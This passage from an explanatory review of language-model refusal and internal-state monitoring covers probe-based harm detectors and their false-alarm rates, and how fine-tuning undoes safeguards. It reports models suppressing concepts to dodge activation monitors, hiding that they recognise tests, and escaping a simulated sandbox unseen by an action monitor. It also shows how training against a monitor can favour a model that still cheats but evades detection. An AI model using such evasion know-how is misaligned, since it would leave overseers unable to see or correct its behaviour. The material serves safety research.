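| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.666 | 0.509 | 5.7% | 0.701 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.551 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.462 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 | 0.133 | 2.6% | 0.717 |

HARC has the best balance here, but its developers ran the comparison and retrained the rival methods themselves. They had trouble getting circuit breakers to work on Qwen and had to rewrite RepBend, so RepBend's refusal of every harmless request may be partly due to their rewrite. None of the disguised requests was designed specifically to defeat HARC.

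In larger models, HARC cut the attack score from 0.618 to 0.064 (Llama 3.1 70B) and from 0.523 to 0.148 (Qwen2.5 72B). Capability hardly changed, but the larger models refused more harmless requests. On a second test of such requests, refusals rose from 2.0% to 7.4% in Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen.

Requests disguised as programming tasks remained the hardest to defend against, with attack scores of 0.290 and 0.340 in the two smaller models. These requests produced almost no signal along either direction, and HARC can only strengthen an existing signal.

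HARC did little to protect Llama 3.1 8B against further harmful training. About 160 harmful examples returned the model to its original behaviour, roughly the same number as with plain SFT, while circuit breakers gave partial protection up to about 400 examples. The paper attributes this to HARC changing only a small part of the model's internal state, which spares other abilities but makes the change easier to reverse.

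### Does a late safeguard have to be fragile?

If a harmful answer is ready by the middle layers and only the last few layers block it, disabling those layers should release the answer. To conclude that a safeguard is fragile because it acts late, we must also assume that only a few components do the blocking and that nothing else can take over.

Suppose a model refuses the bleach-and-ammonia request because "I" leads "Sparkling" by 6 points. In one version, a single late module adds 10 points to the refusal's lead and everything else takes away 4. Without that module, the advertisement leads by 4. In another version, ten late modules add 1 point each, and everything else still takes away 4. Removing any one of them leaves the refusal 5 points ahead, and the advertisement leads only if at least seven are removed. The safeguard is equally late in both versions but much less concentrated in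 the second.

Redundancy is a separate property. If the single module has a backup that stays idle unless the module fails and then adds 10 points itself, the effect is still concentrated in one place, but removing that module no longer changes the outcome. The numbers would be the same if all these modules were at layer 10 instead of layer 38.

A safeguard's depth can still indirectly affect how easily it is undone. Within one pass through the network, only later modules can compensate for a module's failure. A safeguard in the final layer therefore can't have this kind of backup, although several modules in that layer could still contribute to it.

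The experiments don't show a simple link between how late a model's patching effects peak and how fragile its refusal is. All nine trained models in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* had their largest patching effects in late layers, but their rates of harmful answers to adversarial requests ranged from 3.4% to 47.8%. However, a late peak may only reflect a decision made in earlier layers. The concentration of refusal in particular modules didn't predict the failures well either. On StrongREJECT, the reasoning version of Llama, which had much of its refusal in one module, gave harmful answers to 6.7% of requests, while the SFT version of Gemma, whose refusal was evenly spread, did so for 31.0%.

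Changing seven neurons was enough to overcome the detour in GPT-2, even though the detour was neither especially late nor concentrated. The toxic neurons were intact, so the researchers could amplify them without removing the detour. Any safeguard that leaves the underlying ability in place is vulnerable to the same approach, whether it acts early or late.

HARC acted on layers 25 to 28 of Llama's 32 and failed after about 160 harmful examples, while circuit breakers targeted layers 10 and 20 and lasted longer. This fits a link between acting on late layers and being easy to undo, but plain SFT wasn't confined to late layers and failed about as quickly as HARC. How much of the internal state a method changes could explain the difference in durability as well as depth does.

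Attacks also differ in what they reveal about a safeguard. Disabling one module tests fairly directly whether the safeguard depends on that module or has backups elsewhere. Further training adjusts all the trainable weights together, so it can weaken a safeguard and its backups at the same time, or just make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. A disguised request damages no components and may succeed because the model doesn't detect the harm.

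To isolate the effect of depth, researchers could train the same safeguard into the early, middle or late layers of separate copies of one model, matching the copies for refusal rate and for the number of components and backups that implement the safeguard. They would then count the harmful examples needed to undo each version. If the late version took the fewest examples to undo, lateness itself would be a weakness.

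## Monitoring a model through its intermediate layers

Most monitors of deployed models read text, such as the user's request, the model's reply or its written reasoning. A monitor that reads the intermediate layers could raise an alert before the reply begins. It might also catch a harmful request in innocent wording, provided the model had detected the harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies such questions as part of monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

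An internal monitor could look for signs that the model has recognised harm, or for the content of a harmful answer. The three accounts of refusal make the same predictions about recognition but different predictions about content.

| | Harm recognition | Content under late suppression | Content under early diversion | Content under response selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Present | Present, then pushed down | Absent | Present, but weaker than the refusal |
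| The model recognises the harm but answers | Present | Present | Present | Present, and stronger than the refusal |
| The model misses the harm and answers | Absent | Present | Present | Present |

If late suppression explains every refusal, a content monitor on the middle layers will detect a harmful answer every time the model refuses, even if it refuses reliably. The monitor would also have to measure the block that suppresses the answer to tell a successful refusal from a coming failure. Under early diversion, harmful content in the middle layers would mean that the refusal had already failed, so alerts would be rarer and more informative.

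Under all three accounts, a monitor that detects the model's recognition of harm will fail when the model doesn't recognize the harm, as can happen with a disguised request.

### Probes from several layers

The best-known accuracy figure for this kind of monitor comes from Liu, He and colleagues' *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They trained a small probe for each layer on its state at the last token of the prompt. They then chose five to eight layers whose probes worked well but responded differently to reworded requests, and trained one classifier on the combined states. In Llama 3.1 8B, they chose layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. The detector, called Sentinel (unrelated to Weng and colleagues' tool of the same name), takes about 50 milliseconds per prompt.

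Liu and colleagues report up to 99% accuracy before the model generates anything. They got 99% with two Qwen3 models on one set of prompts, which other researchers had reworded to get past filters for sexual content. On two similar sets, accuracy ranged from 88% to 97% across six models. All three sets come from research on image generators.

The training data make these results less impressive. The harmful examples were 1,000 captions of explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 sentences about the warmth and comfort of home life. A probe can separate the two sets by subject without detecting harm in general. In Qwen3 4B, the probes already worked well at the first layer, which also suggests that they relied on vocabulary.

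The detector performed much worse on less familiar data. In one test, which mixed tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, its accuracy was about 84% for all six models. But about 84% of the items were harmful, so flagging every item would have given the same accuracy. The precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report imply that the detector nearly did this, flagging between 91% and 100% of the harmless items. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught only 5% to 26% of the harmful items.

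Combining layers seems to make a monitor harder to fool. When an attacker knew the probes and optimised prompts against them, a detector using a single layer failed every time, while the full detector failed in at most 58% of cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that such attacks are effectively infeasible, which is hard to reconcile with attacks that succeeded more than half the time in the worst case.

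They also argue that late layers override a safety signal that earlier layers still carry. Some rewordings cut refusals by 41% but reduced mid-layer probe performance by only 6%. This could mean that the safety signal remained when the model stopped refusing, but the rewordings did not change the topic, so a probe that detected only the topic would be just as stable. In Qwen2.5 7B, the states for reworded and original requests diverged sharply after layer 25 of 28. But the last layers prepare the first word of the reply, and refusals and answers usually start with different words, so the states would diverge there even if much earlier layers had determined the outcome.

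### How many alerts are real

Even a monitor with 99% accuracy can produce mostly false alerts, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 99 of its 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are correct.

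In general, if a fraction $p$ of requests is harmful, the monitor catches a fraction $s$ of those, and it flags a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones, then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Because $p$ is so small, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the last few points of sensitivity. Raising $s$ from 99% to 100% hardly changes the share of alerts that are real, but cutting $f$ from 1% to 0.1% raises it to about half. With the 26% catch rate from the unfamiliar data and 1% false alarms, only about 2.5% of alerts would be real.

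Whether a 9% share of real alerts is good enough depends on how the alerts are used. If each alert blocks a reply, the monitor wrongly refuses ten harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. If each alert triggers a slower check, 9% may be workable, because the check has to examine only about 1% of the traffic. A second monitor with the same error rates would raise the share of real alerts to about 91%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's. Two probes that read the same model would probably share many of their mistakes.

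### Danger words before the first token

A fairer test of harm recognition uses harmless prompts that sound alarming. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) compares 320 such prompts with 313 requests that a model should refuse. Its protocol, JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition), applies the J-lens to the last token before the reply and counts how many of the top 100 words at each layer are on a fixed list of 170, which includes "dangerous", "illegal" and "cannot". The main score, SafetyAUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt produces more of these words than a randomly chosen harmless one.

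| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful answers to dangerous requests | Refusals, judged by opening words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 6.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 4.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 4B without its refusal direction | 0.593 | 90.4% | 0.0% |

Prosvirnin and colleagues distinguish between a model that recognises a harmful request and refuses it, one that recognises the request but doesn't refuse, and one that has lost the ability to recognise it. A developer who looks only at harmful answers can't tell the last two cases apart, although they need different repairs.

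Gemma is a clear example of recognition with refusal. The 4B model with extra safety training is the main example of recognition without refusal, but grading errors may account for some of its harmful answers. Its training penalised unnecessary refusals, so it responded to dangerous requests by calling them illegal and then offering an alternative. The refusal check did not count this opening as a refusal, and the automatic grader may have graded some safe alternatives as harmful help.

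Qwen3 1.7B seems a better example because it has a fairly high SafetyAUC yet gave harmful answers to a fifth of the dangerous requests. But SafetyAUC is calculated over all the prompts together, so the harmful answers may have come mainly from lost recognition, where the model did not detect that a request was dangerous. Comparing the word counts for answered and refused requests within the same model would show whether this happened.

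The example of lost recognition is also ambiguous, because the word list mixes signs of danger with words of refusal such as "cannot" and "apologize". Removing the refusal direction should make the refusal words rarer even if the model still recognises harm. Separate counts for "dangerous" and "cannot" would show which had disappeared.

Prosvirnin and colleagues also ran each model at three numerical precisions, because developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Going from 16 bits to 8 changed SafetyAUC by at most 0.011. At 4 bits, SafetyAUC fell by 0.041 in Qwen3 1.7B and hardly changed in four other models. It rose by 0.086 in the model without its refusal direction, perhaps because the lower precision partly erased the edit.

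JADR has been proposed as a first check on modified models, so that developers can hold back any version whose score has measurably fallen. Yet the 4-bit version of Qwen3 1.7B, which had a lower JADR score than the original, gave slightly fewer harmful answers (18.8% against 20.4%). The lower score might be an early sign of weakness against other requests, but this experiment doesn't show that.

JADR also counted words for harmful methods and materials, such as "explosive" and "malware", from a list of 84. Qwen3 8B averaged 487 danger words per dangerous prompt, summed over its layers, but only 7 method words. Although these counts look like early diversion, with plenty of recognition and hardly any answer, the scarcity of method words is very weak evidence about whether an answer was forming. With its refusal direction removed, the model averaged just one method word per dangerous prompt,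 yet it gave harmful answers to 90% of those prompts.

### Why a hazardous concept is weak evidence of intent

Method words were also poor at separating dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Their AUC ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. In Qwen3 1.7B, they were more common on the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were written to sound alarming, but real traffic also contains many like them.

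A model needs hazardous concepts for many safe tasks. Suppose one user asks for the bleach-and-ammonia advertisement, another has already mixed the two and feels short of breath, and a website asks the model to decide whether a post about the mixture breaks its rules. The model should refuse the first request and help with the other two. "Toxic" and "chloramine" could be in its middle layers in all three cases, and it would do worse at each task without them. The experiment with "France" showed something similar, since the model needed the concept to avoid saying the word.

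Finding "chloramine" in a J-lens list wouldn't show how the model was using it, as with the words counted in *DANGERLENS*. It wouldn't show the user's intent either. A strong danger signal suggests that the request is harmful, but it may also be what leads the model to refuse.

A signal that tracks what the model does would be more useful for monitoring. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes to detect the signal in real time.

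### Whether a model can hide from the monitor

A monitor is also less useful if a model can change its own internal states. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters can do this. As in the copying experiments on Claude, each model had to copy a neutral sentence while following an instruction such as "think about bread" or "do not think about bread". The researchers then measured how far the model's states pointed along a direction representing bread.

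Most models could strengthen a concept on instruction, and most could set it roughly to a level from 1 to 4. Models could also shift a concept towards the start, middle or end of the sentence, but none could confine it to a particular layer. Overall control scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.54 and didn't rise with model size. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, and within most families the newer models scored lower. In two OLMo models, control grew during ordinary training, although they weren't trained for it at any stage.

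The monitors detected a concept far better when the model was told to think about it than when it was told not to. In nine models, at a 1% false-alarm rate, probes caught nearly every "think about" trial, except in the two newest designs, but only 5% to 21% of the "do not think about" trials. The J-lens ranked the forbidden concept among its top ten words on fewer than 10% of trials in 11 of 13 models. The concept never appeared in the output of a tool that describes internal states in sentences, which was tested on 500 trials.

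Kowalski and colleagues describe this as evading the monitors, which is probably too strong. Most models only lowered the concept to about the level it had with no instruction. Copying a sentence about a crowded bus doesn't require thinking about bread, so a monitor that finds no bread may be right. A model hiding a harmful plan would have to keep using the plan while making it unreadable, and this experiment didn't test whether models can do that. The instruction was also written in the prompt, where any text monitor would have found it.

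The J-lens result differs from the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the forbidden concept nearly always showed up somewhere in the sentence. The models differ, and Kowalski and colleagues also had fewer chances to find each concept because they read it only at its most responsive layer. They found that control was concentrated in the upper half of the network, so as a precaution monitors could also read lower layers, provided the relevant signal has formed there.

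A harder case is a model that recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. When AISI asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues cite these figures as a reason to look inside the model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

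To test monitoring methods against a known answer, researchers trained Qwen3.5 27B to put the symbol "§" in its reply whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention any of this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from internal states recorded before it appeared, using ten probes, 22 J-lens readouts based on words about testing and deployment, and a model trained to answer questions about internal states. None of the three approaches consistently did better than chance.

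That is a poor result for the J-lens, especially since the model relied on fairly obvious cues. But the symbol is an imperfect label for whether the model recognised a test. When the prompt identified it as the kind of model that uses the symbol, the model wrote "§" on 99.7% of questions from a general knowledge test but on only 5.0% of requests from HarmBench, compared with 14.8% of ordinary conversations. On one set of agent tasks, the symbol appeared in just 0.4% of runs even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. Some of the monitors' apparent errors could therefore be cases where the model recognised the test but left out the symbol.

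Donnelly and colleagues also built every monitor on the original model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. The later training may have changed how the model represents being tested. Developers of a real monitor could face the same problem, because they wouldn't know in advance which interactions a model had classified as tests without showing it in its output.

### Internal monitoring as a backstop

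*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), an AISI report from May, draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight of AI could degrade. It calls methods that read internal states "a promising backstop" that isn't yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Simple probes are the exception, as developers have begun to use them in products. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, also says that future systems may lack internal representations that people can interpret, which the J-lens depends on.

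AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are already weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. It also describes a test in which AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for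 earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, but it still refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

These tests covered monitors that read actions and written reasoning, so they don't show how well a monitor of intermediate layers would have done. But the results make such a monitor more valuable, because a model that solves a hard problem without writing anything down must do the reasoning in its internal states. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), an OpenAI study, predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models improve, and names internal states as another possible source of evidence.

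### Training against the monitor

Once a monitor works, developers may want to use it in training by penalising the model whenever the monitor raises an alert. But the model can avoid the penalty by evading detection without changing its behaviour.

Suppose, as an invented example, that cheating on a task earns 1 point and an alert from the monitor subtracts 2, while honest work earns nothing because the task is too hard. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, a cheating model scores 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 on average, so honest work scores higher. But if the model's internal states change so that the monitor catches only 5%, cheating scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 on average. Training that rewards the higher score would then favour a model that still cheats but rarely sets off the monitor.

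Training could defeat a probe with quite a small change. The probe reads the state along one direction, so training can stop it from detecting the behaviour by shifting the state along that direction alone. If the behaviour depends on other parts of the state, it continues. Evading the probe is harder when the model needs the information the probe reads, which is a good reason to monitor signals that interventions have shown to affect the behaviour. Kowalski and colleagues point to earlier work in which further training taught models to evade probes. They advise against training models on activation monitors, or on their own benchmark, because this risks hiding the capability instead of removing it.

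Safety methods that train on internal states raise a milder form of the problem. HARC pushes a model's states towards the harmfulness direction when a request is harmful. A monitor that read the same direction afterwards would partly measure whether the training had moved the states as intended. Repeatedly holding back models with low JADR scores could have a similar effect, by favouring versions that produce more danger words whether or not they behave better.

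Developers could check for hidden signals by keeping one monitor out of training and model selection, preferably one that reads different layers by a different method. They would also need tests that measure the behaviour directly. If those tests still found the behaviour after the training monitor had stopped detecting it, training would have hidden the signal from that monitor. The separate monitor might still detect it, but a change that hides a signal from one monitor can hide it from others too.
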